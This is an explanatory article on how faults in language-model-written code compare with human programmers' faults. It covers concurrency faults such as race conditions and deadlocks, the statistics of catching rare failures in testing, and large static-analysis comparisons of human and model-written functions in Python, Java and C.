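# How Errors in Machine-Written Code Differ from Human Errors, and How They Are Found

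## How machines write code, and what it means for their errors to differ

Machine-written code is code that a language model produces, whether the model suggests a line at a time to a person who is typing or carries out a whole task with little supervision. A language model is a statistical program that continues a given text, and it is trained on very large collections of writing, including code. Claude, Gemini and the GPT series are well-known examples. Over some seventy years, engineers have learned which mistakes to expect from human programmers and have built tests, tools and review habits around that knowledge. If models make different mistakes, or the same ones in different places, some of these protections may miss them. Whether this happens is an open question. Much of the worry concerns timing, because a program can pass all its tests and then fail under heavy use when two things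 happen in an order that nobody had tried.

### From prediction to program

A language model works on tokens, which are fragments of text a few characters long, such as a short word, a bracket or part of a variable's name. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A forty-line function takes several hundred rounds. Because of the randomness, the same request can produce different programs.

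The model gets these probabilities from training, in which a laboratory runs it over existing text and adjusts its internal numbers until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next. Much of the code in that text comes from public sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), a review since extended to 126 studies from 2020 to June 2026, points out that these sites contain buggy and insecure code, so a model can learn a defect along with the pattern that contains it. Laboratories also train recent models with rewards for code that passes tests, so their output is not purely an imitation of existing code.

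The model's output depends on its context, which consists of the request, any files the software has supplied, and the tokens already written, up to a fixed limit. Newer models accept much longer contexts than older ones, but a convention the team agreed on in a meeting, or the number of customers who log in on a Monday morning, does not affect the code unless a person or a tool adds it to the context.

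A coding agent runs a model in a loop. Software lets the model edit files, run commands and run tests, and adds the result of each action to the model's context, until the model's output indicates that the task is done. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that its engineers copied short snippets from a chatbot until 2025, when agents began to edit whole files. Agents now also run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In one of the company's standing tests, an agent receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. If a mistake fails a check, the agent receives an error message it can act on, but a mistake that the checks miss produces no message and can remain in the code when the loop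 ends.

A human programmer usually starts with an intention for the code and a memory, partial and sometimes wrong, of the system around it, including which other parts rely on this function, what broke last year, and why an odd-looking line is there. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) makes a philosophical argument that human errors arise from cognitive causes such as limited working memory, fatigue, confirmation bias and deadline pressure, while a model's errors arise from statistical prediction over its training data. He adds that a person who notices a mistake can reflect and revise, but a model cannot recognise a failure until a human has defined what failure is.

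That last claim has held up only in part. Chacón Sartori himself acknowledged in May 2025 that agents which check one another's work correct some mistakes, though early mistakes tended to persist. A year later Anthropic described an agent investigating a live incident in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The agent tried one setting after another, isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This shows that an agent can find a cause by experiment, but it is a single success that the vendor chose, and with a crash there is little need to define what counts as failure.

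A larger gap in the argument is that different causes need not produce different errors. A tired programmer and a model that reproduces a common slip can write the same wrong comparison operator, and programmers copy patterns from Stack Overflow too. Chacón Sartori grants that the two sorts of error sometimes look alike on the surface. Different origins are a good reason to look for different faults, but the only way to confirm that they exist is to examine the code and how it behaves when run.

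### How much code models write

Google and Anthropic both publish the share of their own code that models write. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at more than a quarter in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026, he put it at 75% of all new code, subject to approval by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next '26*). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, the code accepted into the company's shared codebase, by May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus gives a figure of more than 90% for September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

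All of these figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the models in question. The figures also measure different things. Anthropic's 80% covers lines in production that its records can attribute to Claude; its leaders had already estimated 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. In its prospectus, the company counts "contributions" without defining the term, as Infobae notes, and warns that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore reflect a change in what is counted.

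Nobody has measured the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" is a broad category, and the respondents were guessing about their own work.

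The volume of code has grown along with the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company cautions that line counts measure quantity rather than quality, and it reports that human review has become a bottleneck. If the number of mistakes per thousand lines stayed the same, eight times as many lines would contain eight times as many mistakes, with perhaps the same number of reviewers to find them.

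Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* summarises an October 2026 interview in which Pichai called his own 75% figure "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. This leaves little recent code at Google that a researcher comparing human and machine authors could safely label as human.

### Faults, failures and latent faults

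Suppose that a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and that the program behind its website contains this line:

`if total > 50: delivery = 0`

The sign should be `>=`, "greater than or equal to". The wrong sign is a fault, a defect in the code, which programmers also call a bug. A failure occurs when the running system does the wrong thing, such as charging for delivery when a customer's basket comes to exactly £50. Until the first such order, the fault is latent, meaning that it is present in running software but has not yet caused a failure. The terms of the offer are the specification, the statement of what the program must do, and without a specification nobody could say whether `>` or `>=` was the mistake.

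Failures are therefore an incomplete guide to faults. The number of failures depends on how people use the program as well as how well it was written. In the same interview, Pichai cited a one-third reduction at Google in code rollbacks, in which developers restore an earlier version after a bug or another issue. That is welcome if it holds up, but developers roll back code only after somebody notices a problem, so the figure doesn't include latent faults.

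### Two people and one bank balance

A basket of exactly £50 triggers the delivery fault every time, but timing faults occur less consistently. They arise in programs that run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at once over the same memory. A busy server may run hundreds of threads.

Anna and Ben share a bank account that holds £100. Anna pays in £30 at the same moment as Ben pays in £50, and the bank's program handles each deposit in its own thread. Each thread reads the stored balance, then writes back the sum of that balance and the deposit. The steps may fall in this order:

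| Anna's thread | Ben's thread | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|
| reads £100 | | £100 |
| | reads £100 | £100 |
| writes £130 | | £130 |
| | writes £150 | £150 |

The account should hold £180, but Anna's £30 is missing. Each possible order of the steps is called an interleaving. Two threads of two steps each have six interleavings. Two of them give the right balance, because one deposit finishes before the other begins, and the other four lose a deposit. Real threads run these steps so quickly that they seldom overlap, which is one reason tests miss such faults.

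A concurrency fault causes failure only under some interleavings or loads. This one is a race condition, because the result depends on which thread accesses the memory first. It is also a data race, a narrower term that applies when two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it.

The usual remedy is a lock, a marker that only one thread can hold at a time. If each thread takes the account's lock before it reads the balance and releases it after it writes, the second deposit has to wait for the first, and the account ends at £180. The thread must keep the lock between the read and the write. If it releases the lock after reading and takes it again to write, every access to memory is still synchronised, so there is no data race. But the steps can still happen in the order shown in the table, and Anna's £30 can still be lost.

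Chacón Sartori expects models to go wrong in this way. His example is a Python program that assigns tasks to many workers at once, subject to cost limits and rules about which tasks must come first. He reports that models readily supply the standard locks but mishandle the logic that the locks should protect. For instance, one rule is that a failed task returns to the pool but is not immediately retried in the same failing combination. People also find such programs hard to write, so evidence of a difference would require comparison with human attempts at the same specification.

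Locks can also cause deadlock, in which threads wait forever for each other. A transfer needs the locks on both accounts. If one thread moves money from the joint account to Anna's savings while another moves money from her savings to the joint account, each can lock the account it is drawing from and then wait for the lock the other holds. Making every thread take the locks in the same order, such as by account number, prevents this. The bank could also use a single lock for all its accounts. That would prevent both this deadlock and the lost deposit, but it would cause lock contention, because every customer's thread would have to wait for the same lock, and transfers would become very slow on a busy day.

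### Five things that "different" can mean

Someone who says that machines make different errors from people may be making any of five claims. One can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one may not support another.

The boldest claim is that models produce new kinds of fault. The usual candidate is hallucination, where the model calls a function that does not exist. Gao and colleagues attribute a substantial proportion of the most common bugs in machine-written code to it. Yet people misremember function names too, so this may be an old kind of fault that has become more frequent. To settle the point, researchers would have to sort faults from both sources into categories without knowing which source each came from, and find a category that contains only machine faults. They would need a large sample to show that human faults don't also occur in that category. If none of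 300 human faults falls into it, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, by the statistical rule of thumb that zero cases in *n* are consistent with a rate of up to 3/*n*.

A more modest possibility is that models may make the same mistakes as people but in different proportions. A list of machine bugs cannot show this by itself. The review by Gao and colleagues finds that functional and stability bugs (roughly, wrong behaviour and crashes) are the most common, but a list for human code might well begin the same way. Evidence would have to come from people and models doing the same tasks, with equal effort spent searching both sets of code for faults. The comparison also depends on whether each type of fault is measured as a share of all faults or per line of code. Suppose 10,000 lines of machine code contain 100 faults and 10,000 lines of human code contain 50, and 10 of the faults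 in each are race conditions. Race conditions then make up 10% of the machine faults and 20% of the human faults, but are equally common per thousand lines.

Machine and human errors may also differ in where they occur. A reviewer who is short of time tends to look hardest at the parts that would be hard for a person to write, which makes sense if a person wrote the code. But a model may get an intricate formula right and then make a mistake in a routine line because that line depends on a file outside its context. Researchers could test for this difference by asking programmers to rate the difficulty of each part of a program in advance, then comparing the ratings of the parts where models and people make errors.

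Training favours what is typical, so a model's mistakes may also appear in tidy, conventional code, with sensible names and locks in the usual places. Whether this makes them harder to spot depends on readers as well as code. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers matched faults from people and models, hiding who wrote the code, and counting how many of each they find. Programmers' reports so far do not favour the idea. Gao and colleagues describe an online survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who called most bug patterns in model output easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which are closer to the mistakes developers make themselves. But respondents can report only the faults they eventually noticed, so their answers leave out any that fooled them completely.

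The remaining claim is that the same fault may recur wherever people use the same model. Chacón Sartori imagines a slip in preparing training data that replaces `cout`, the usual C++ command for displaying text, with Python's `print`. A model trained on that data would write the same flawed C++ for everyone who asked. Statisticians call errors correlated when programs by seemingly independent authors fail on the same inputs more often than chance predicts. If two programs each fail independently on 10% of inputs, both should fail on about 1%, so a joint rate of 5% would point to a common cause. Researchers could also search unrelated projects for the same faulty passage. People copy from textbooks and from one another, so a human baseline is necessary here too. For example, a study could give the same task to twenty programmers working separately and to one model twenty times.

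## Theory: why timing faults escape tests

Timing faults are hard to test for, whether a person or a machine wrote the code. A program's steps can run in a vast number of orders, and the harmful orders may almost never occur on the tester's computer.

### Two threads and a counter

Suppose two threads each add one to a shared counter, such as a website's visitor count, using the line `counter = counter + 1`. *Concurrency*, by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2021), a textbook chapter on threads, shows that a common type of processor carries out this line as three instructions, which read the value from memory, add one to a private copy, and write the result back. If the two threads' steps overlap, one of the additions can disappear, as Anna's £30 did. Programmers call this a lost update.

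Each thread's three steps always happen in the same order, so an interleaving depends only on which three of the six places go to the first thread. There are C(6,3) = 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose them. As with the two deposits, the total is correct only if one thread finishes before the other begins, which happens in 2 of the 20.

The number of interleavings grows very quickly with the number of threads and steps. Two threads of 10 steps each have C(20,10) = 184,756, and a third thread of 10 steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. A machine that tried a thousand interleavings a second would finish the first set in about three minutes and the second in about 176 years, and real threads run for millions of steps.

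### Why the test usually passes

The share of interleavings that lose an update is a poor guide to how often a test will fail. If all 20 interleavings of the counter were equally likely, a test would fail nine times in ten, and somebody would soon fix the fault. The bank account had two steps per thread and gave the right balance in 2 of 6 interleavings. The counter has an extra step, in which the thread adds one to its private copy. No other thread can see that copy, so the extra step doesn't affect when an update is lost, but it lowers the share of correct interleavings from a third to a tenth.

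The probability depends on how the machine runs the threads. A processor core usually runs one thread for a few milliseconds before the operating system switches to another. If it switches every 5 milliseconds and the three instructions take one nanosecond, a switch interrupts about one addition in 5 million. With several cores, two threads can run at the same time, but a thread that makes only one addition often finishes before the other starts. One of the two safe interleavings therefore happens nearly every time.

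To make the fault visible, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau have each of two threads add 1 to a shared counter 10 million times. One sample run gives the correct total of 20,000,000, and two others give 19,345,221 and 19,221,041. One collision can erase many additions, so these losses of 3% to 4% need not come from hundreds of thousands of separate collisions. If the first thread pauses between its read and its write, the second may make several hundred thousand additions in the meantime. When the first thread resumes, it writes back its old value plus one and erases those additions.

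The same source code can fail often or hardly ever, depending on how a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Brown University's *Lecture 22* describes a similar program with four threads. With optimisation on, the compiler replaces each thread's loop of 10 million additions with a single addition of 10 million. The program then appears to work, but if it is run many times, it eventually prints 30,000,000 or 20,000,000 instead of 40,000,000. The fault is still there, but each thread now has one chance to trigger it instead of 10 million.

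### How many clean runs are enough

Call the probability that a single run fails *p*. A run then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

`1 - (1 - p)^n`

For a fault with a *p* of one in a million, the formula gives these figures:

| Test runs | Chance of at least one failure |
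|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A team that wants a 95% chance of catching the fault needs enough runs to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Here that means about 3 million runs, or 35 days of continuous testing at one run a second. Halving *p* roughly doubles the number of runs, which is a serious obstacle for safety-critical systems, where the tolerable failure rate can be far lower.

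Now suppose the program runs in a service that handles 100 million requests a day, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of failure. The fault occurs about 100 times a day, or once every 14 minutes. Customers send 3 million requests, as many as the test team ran in 35 days, in about 43 minutes.

After 3 million clean runs, the team can say that a fault with a *p* of one in a million or more would probably have caused a failure. The 95% isn't the probability that the program is free of faults, because a fault with a *p* of one in a billion would almost certainly have gone undetected.

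A case at Microsoft shows how slowly repetition works in practice. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues) describes a library with a test that ran several hundred times a night. The test passed for many months, then one night never finished. If "several hundred" means 300 and "many months" means six, that is one failure in about 54,000 runs. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing the failure again would take some 160,000 runs, or a year and a half of nights. The test always passed when the researchers reran it in the ordinary way. They then ran it under a tool that controls scheduling and tries a different interleaving each time, and it deadlocked after 6,737 interleavings, in just over 20 seconds. Ordinary scheduling hardly ever produced the harmful order, even though that order was not especially hard to reach.

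### When *p* is zero in the laboratory

All these calculations assume that *p* is the same in testing as in use, and often it isn't. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (Silva, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) measures how much *p* can change for flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. The researchers ran the tests of 52 open-source projects 300 times on each of a range of machine configurations. They found that 46.5% of the flaky tests failed at significantly different rates when resources were short. Processor capacity mattered most. One test failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processors and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a processor. For a 95% chance of seeing that test fail at least once, a team would need about 450 runs on the larger machine and about 10 on the smaller one.

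Flaky tests have many causes besides concurrency, so the 46.5% is not a figure for timing faults alone. The sample also includes only tests that failed at least occasionally in the laboratory, so it misses any fault that never appears there.

Some timing faults escape tests because they cannot occur on the hardware used for testing. In *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 200 concurrency faults that developers had fixed in the core of the Linux operating system. They judged that 45% of these could not occur in the virtual machines of Syzbot, the leading service that tests the kernel continuously. Most such machines imitate a few common processors and devices, while the faults needed particular network cards, graphics chips or processor designs. In one case, two processors each recorded that they had finished a task and then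 checked whether all the others had finished. On the PowerPC design, one processor's writes can reach another late. Each processor could therefore read an outdated record and leave a final step to the other, so that neither carried it out. Even 3 million clean runs on a machine where this delay cannot happen would not show that the fault is absent.

The number of cores also matters, because some overlaps are much more likely, or only possible, when two cores work at the same moment. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008), a study of timing faults in four large programs, quotes a Mozilla browser developer who had seen a failure once on a machine called *g* and never on any other. The developer guessed, "Perhaps the dual processor of g makes it occur".

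Heavy load can also trigger a fault. Lu and colleagues describe a version of the MySQL database that assumed a thread was deadlocked if it waited too long for a lock, and restarted itself. Its programmers had underestimated how busy the database would get. With 2,048 worker threads, threads that were not deadlocked waited longer than the limit, and the server kept crashing. In the Linux sample, Gong and colleagues found a change to memory management that made programs faster with 2 to 20 threads but caused severe lock contention with hundreds, so a test with 20 threads would have shown an improvement.

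Trying to observe a failure can make it disappear. Programmers call such a fault a Heisenbug, after Werner Heisenberg, the physicist associated with the idea that observing a thing disturbs it. Musuvathi and colleagues note that adding debugging statements sometimes makes the harmful interleavings far less likely. Suppose a programmer debugging the counter adds a line that writes to a log before each addition. Writing to the log may take a thousand times as long as the addition, so each thread spends a much smaller part of its time between the read and the write. The log usually has its own lock as well, and threads that queue for it tend to reach the counter one at a time. The lost updates stop, then return when the programmer removes the log line. A log line between the read and the write would have the opposite effect, because it lengthens the gap in which another thread can interfere.

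### What human programmers got wrong

The study by Lu and colleagues is also the usual baseline for human-written code, since it dates from long before models wrote production code. The researchers searched the bug databases of MySQL, the Apache web server, Mozilla and the OpenOffice office suite for words such as "race" and "deadlock". They picked about 500 matching reports that explained the cause clearly, checked them by hand, and kept the 105 that described real concurrency faults, 31 of them deadlocks.

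Of the other 74 faults, 72 followed one or both of two patterns. In an atomicity violation, such as the lost update, the programmer means several steps to happen as a unit, but the code lets another thread run between them. In MySQL, one thread checked that a status message existed and then wrote it out, but a second thread could clear the message in between, which crashed the program. In an order violation, the programmer assumes that one step comes before another but does nothing to enforce it. One Mozilla thread created a second thread and then stored a reference to it, but the second thread could start quickly enough to use the reference before the first had stored it. Atomicity violations accounted for 51 of the faults and order violations for 24, with three faults counted in both groups.

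A lock doesn't necessarily fix an order violation, because it makes threads take turns but doesn't set which goes first. Programmers fixed only 20 of the 74 faults by adding or changing locks. Chacón Sartori complains that models supply the standard locks but mishandle the logic around them, a difficulty that people had too.

In 101 of the 105 cases, the fault needed no more than two threads to cause a failure, even though the servers ran hundreds. In 97 cases, or 92%, the failure was certain once at most four memory accesses or lock operations happened in a particular order. A heavy load made many of these failures more likely because the processor switched between threads more often, but the harmful order still involved only two threads.

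This makes the problem smaller for anyone who can control the order of the steps. Two threads that each make 100 memory accesses can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 ways, but their 200 accesses contain only about 65 million groups of four, each with at most 24 orders. Checking those orders is still a lot of work, but a computer can do it, and many search tools depend on this difference.

Low probability also interfered with repairs. Of the 57 Mozilla faults, 17 received at least one incorrect patch. Six of the 23 incorrect patches made the original failure rarer without removing it. A patch that cuts *p* from one in a thousand to one in a million will pass the 3,000 runs that would have been enough to expose the original fault, and the team may well close the report. For some deadlocks, programmers knowingly accepted fixes that introduced new timing faults because they expected those faults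 to occur very rarely.

The sample is biased as a baseline because it contains faults that somebody noticed, reported, understood and fixed, and a fault that involves five threads and fails once a year is unlikely to get that far. The reliance on keywords adds to this bias. Shao, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Identifying Concurrency Bug Reports via Linguistic Patterns*, found that only 53.8% of the reports a keyword search returned for the data-processing system Hadoop were about concurrency, and only 36.3% for a similar system, Spark. Checking by hand, as Lu and colleagues did, removes false matches but cannot recover reports that describe a timing fault without using any of the expected words.

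The results from Linux make the baseline more convincing, though Gong and colleagues also relied on keywords. When they tested their filter on 100 random kernel changes, it caught three of the five that fixed concurrency faults. Their 200 faults come from fixes made between 2019 and mid-2023, so people probably wrote nearly all of the faulty code. Triggering 98.5% of the faults took no more than two threads, and 90.7% of those that were not deadlocks followed the same two patterns. However, 27.5% appeared only when a hardware device interrupted the processor at a bad moment, a condition that ordinary applications seldom have to handle directly.

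The 104 kernel faults that could be dated had been in the code for an average of 1,258 days before somebody fixed them, compared with 765 days for kernel faults of all kinds. Only 7.5% of the 200 faults came with a way to reproduce the failure. A study that compared new human-written and machine-written programs over six months would miss most faults that take this long to surface, whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

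### What the author can change

The formula does not depend on who wrote the code. If a person and a model write the same counter without a lock, *p* is the same for both on the same machine under the same load. A difference could still arise if one of them leaves out the lock more often, which only experiments can measure. Authorship may also affect what happens around the code, even if people and models make identical mistakes.

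The effect of code volume is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a team has enough machines for 3 million test runs and uses them all on one program, which gives it a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears once in a million runs on average. If models help the team write eight programs of that size in the same time, the same machines can give each program only 375,000 runs, and the chance falls to 31%. The team could buy more machines, but people who can read code that uses threads are harder to find.

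Reading code matters because people find many timing faults that way. Gong and colleagues could tell how 85 of the kernel faults were found. People found 56 of them through code review or their own testing or debugging, and automated tools found the other 29. For about half of the Mozilla faults, Lu and colleagues saw no sign that the programmers had used information from any tool. If reviewers read machine-written code less carefully, or look in the wrong places, they weaken a check that testing cannot easily replace.

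Someone also has to know what the code was meant to do. Both patterns in the human baseline depend on intention, because two steps should have stayed together or one should have come first. If a thread releases a lock between reading a balance and writing it, the release may be a mistake or a deliberate way to let other work proceed, and the code alone doesn't show which. A reviewer can ask a human author why the lock is where it is. A model asked the same question may give a plausible account of the finished code rather than a record of the original reason.

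The contrast is weaker for old code. After 1,258 days, a human author may have forgotten the reason or left the company. Even so, researchers have worked out the intention behind hundreds of faults from patches and discussions. A team that keeps its requests to a coding agent, and any rules about which steps belong together, might even have a better record than a colleague's memory.

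## Comparisons of human and machine code

For *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) collected 507,044 cases in Python and Java in which people and models had written code for the same purpose. Each case starts with a function (a named piece of a program that does one job) that somebody had published on GitHub with a docstring, a short description of what the function does. Three language models then wrote their own versions from the docstring. The same team's follow-up, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), added 280,518 functions in C, a language common in operating systems and embedded devices, for a total of 787,562 functions from about 34,000 projects.

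The models are small or old by current standards. The ChatGPT versions came from an existing collection made with GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2023. The team generated the others with DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, two models of about 32 billion parameters that anyone can download. For C, they used gpt-oss-20B, another OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT. When they compared the two OpenAI models on 2,000 tasks, gpt-oss wrote longer functions and, in Python, triggered more warnings, so its results in C are weak evidence about ChatGPT.

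Pairing the functions removes differences in the task, but the studies still compare finished human code with first drafts from the models. The human code came from popular projects, where developers could run it, revise it and respond to complaints before the researchers collected it. The models had one attempt, with no tests and no view of the surrounding project. In Java, 15.5% of DeepSeek-Coder's answers were empty or had syntax errors, compared with 0.1% of the human functions. People also make many syntax errors, but they correct them before publishing.

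### Sorting faults by their repair

Neither study ran the code. The researchers used static analysis, which checks code for known bad patterns, with a different tool for each language: Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. Each tool has its own rules and its own names for them. To compare the results, the team assigned every rule to a category in Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme that Ram Chillarege and colleagues published in 1992. The scheme classifies a fault by the correction it needs, and "orthogonal" means that the categories should not overlap. The team used six of its eight categories:

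| Defect type | What the correction changes | Python rules | Java rules | C rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | how a variable gets its value | 46 | 13 | 38 |
| Algorithm | the steps or branching of the computation | 118 | 88 | 48 |
| Interface | how a function exchanges information with other code | 113 | 12 | 61 |
| Checking | tests of inputs and results, and error handling | 23 | 26 | 33 |
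| Timing | locks and the order of events | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Function, class or object | how the code is organised into units | 49 | 76 | 59 |

The mapping of warnings to defect types requires judgement and is not fully consistent. For example, when a function ignores a parameter, which is a value it receives from the code that calls it, the warning counts as an assignment defect in Python but as a function, class or object defect in C. Comparisons between authors in the same language are therefore more reliable than comparisons between languages.

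Only one of the 350 Python rules concerns timing. It looks for lines like this:

`with threading.Lock():`

This line creates a new lock and takes it immediately, so each thread gets its own lock and never waits for another. If the bank's program used this line, both deposits would look protected, but Anna's £30 could still disappear. Pylint found the mistake 16 times in ChatGPT's code and never in the other code compared. It is a good example of a fault in conventional-looking code, but people had probably made it before, since Pylint has a rule against it. The 16 cases do not show how often locks were missing, because the rule does not look for missing locks. Cotroneo and colleagues acknowledge that Pylint is poorly suited to finding synchronisation faults.

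### What the tools found in each language

In Python, interface defects made up more than 56% of the warnings about human code. Most of these came from a single rule against using parts of an object whose names begin with an underscore, which accounted for 202,259 of the 429,247 human warnings, or 47%. Programmers use the underscore to mark something as internal, but Python does not enforce this convention, and Cotroneo and colleagues point out that experienced programmers often break it on purpose. For all three models, assignment defects were the most common type instead. DeepSeek-Coder also wrote many classes with hardly any content, and Qwen2.5-Coder often reused a name that already had a meaning elsewhere in the file.

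Algorithm defects made up 48% of the warnings in human Java code. The most common warnings were for too many branches or for creating new objects inside a loop. Code with these problems is hard to maintain or slow, but it may still give correct answers. DeepSeek-Coder's warnings were mainly in the categories "function, class or object" (33%) and "checking" (31%). It often left in lines that print messages to the screen, which programmers use for debugging and normally remove. The warnings for ChatGPT and Qwen2.5-Coder were spread more evenly across the categories.

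In C, interface defects accounted for between 34% and 48% of each author's warnings. Most came from a rule that warns when two neighbouring parameters have the same type, because a caller could swap them by accident. This rule produced 96% of the human interface defects and 94% of those for gpt-oss. But the models were given each function's signature, the line that gives its name and parameters, so a model that followed the request had to repeat the human author's choice. These warnings are therefore a poor measure of the model's own tendencies. DeepSeek-Coder again differed from the other authors. In 17,010 cases it ignored the return value of a function that can fail, and it frequently declared variables that any part of the program could change, which would be a hazard in a program with several threads.

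### The unused arguments

All the models left parameters unused more often than people did in Python and C, though by very different margins:

| Author | Unused in Python | Unused in C |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27,000 | 17,435 |
| OpenAI model | 32,992 | 22,567 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 111,703 | 87,606 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 213,264 | 52,932 |

Improta and colleagues suggest that the models copy parameters from the request without working them into the code. The experiment's set-up may explain part of this. A human author chose the parameters knowing what the rest of the project would supply. If a docstring explains only two of four parameters, a model has to guess what the others are for or leave them unused. According to Cotroneo and colleagues, ChatGPT received only the docstring, so it would have been free to choose its own parameters. Its Python functions averaged 1.66 parameters, compared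 with 2.32 in the human versions, so it had fewer to leave unused. However, gpt-oss received the signature in C and still left far fewer parameters unused than DeepSeek-Coder, so the choice of model matters too.

An unused parameter may not be a fault. Gao and colleagues reproduce a function ChatGPT wrote to find how often the most frequent substring of a text occurs, given a minimum and maximum substring length and a limit on the number of different letters. The code never uses the maximum, which they list as a maintainability problem, but its answer is correct. Any longer substring begins with one of the minimum length that occurs at least as often and has no more different letters, so the program needs to check only the minimum length. The same warning could point to a serious mistake in a function that ignores its `currency` parameter, but the tool reports both cases in the same way.

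### Fewer faults or more?

The results that Cotroneo and colleagues report can support opposite conclusions about whether people or models write more defective code. Averaged over the three models, about 4,000 fewer machine functions than human functions contained a defect in Python, but about 22,000 more did in Java. The Java excess is due to DeepSeek-Coder, which wrote 155,077 defective functions, compared with 76,049 for people. The other two models average about 6,700 fewer than people.

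The unit of measurement matters as much as the choice of model. Human functions were roughly twice as long, so they had more room for faults. Dividing the total number of warnings by the approximate number of lines gives these rates for people and the OpenAI models:

| Language | Human warnings | OpenAI warnings | Human, per 1,000 lines | OpenAI, per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 429,247 | 185,110 | 118 | 95 |
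| Python without the underscore rule | 226,988 | 178,002 | 62 | 92 |
| Java | 202,129 | 161,056 | 65 | 81 |
| C | 224,585 | 190,828 | 30 | 47 |

The OpenAI models have fewer warnings in every row, but more warnings per line in every row except the first, where the result depends on a single disputed rule. The per-line rates are rough because each line count is the average function length multiplied by the number of functions. The averages also depend on the method. Qwen2.5-Coder's typical Python function is 4.5 lines long in the 2025 paper and 7.2 in the 2026 paper.

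The right unit depends on whether the model's shorter code does the whole job. A count per function is fair if the model does the same job in half the space, but it favors a model that leaves out half the job, because missing code cannot trigger a warning. Improta and colleagues think that the models omitted error handling, unusual cases and checks on input. That is plausible for Python and Java functions written from docstrings of about 25 tokens, but the team did not test whether the functions did what the docstrings described, so a one-line function that always returned zero could pass as clean.

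### Security weaknesses

The team searched separately for security weaknesses with a tool called Semgrep, which matches patterns in the text of a program. They sorted the results by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the ways in which software can be open to attack. The share of functions with at least one finding was as follows:

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
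| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

In Python, much of the models' excess came from command injection, in which a program passes a user's text to the operating system, letting an attacker run commands. Semgrep reported it 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in human code. In C, by contrast, human code had 13,565 high-severity findings, more than any model's code. Most of the gap came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Qwen2.5-Coder's low figure in C is partly misleading because 16% of its answers were empty or unreadable to the tools.

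C also offers functions that are easy to misuse, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. Semgrep reported potentially dangerous functions of this sort 8,606 times in human code and 11,027 times in DeepSeek-Coder's. It reported them less often in the other two models' code than in human code.

In the C code, Semgrep reported race conditions 3,089 times for human programmers, 3,739 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 5,231 for gpt-oss and 6,593 for DeepSeek-Coder. Per line, the rate for gpt-oss is about three times the human rate. Improta and colleagues describe these as faults in which a program checks something and then acts on it. For example, a program may check that a user is allowed to open a file, and an attacker may swap the file before the program opens it. This is an atomicity violation, the most common pattern in the human baseline of Lu and colleagues. Semgrep can detect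 it only when the check and the action follow a familiar form, so the counts suggest that the models repeat that form more often than people do, but don't measure how often they make timing faults in general.

### Warnings in routine code

Improta and colleagues also measured how predictable each author's code is. They trained simple statistical models to guess the next token from the few before it, then tested them on code by the same author. They replaced all names with placeholders to measure structure rather than vocabulary. Human code was the least predictable in Python, Java and C. In Python, the remaining uncertainty was about 0.95 bits per token for human code, 0.82 for ChatGPT and Qwen2.5-Coder, and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder.

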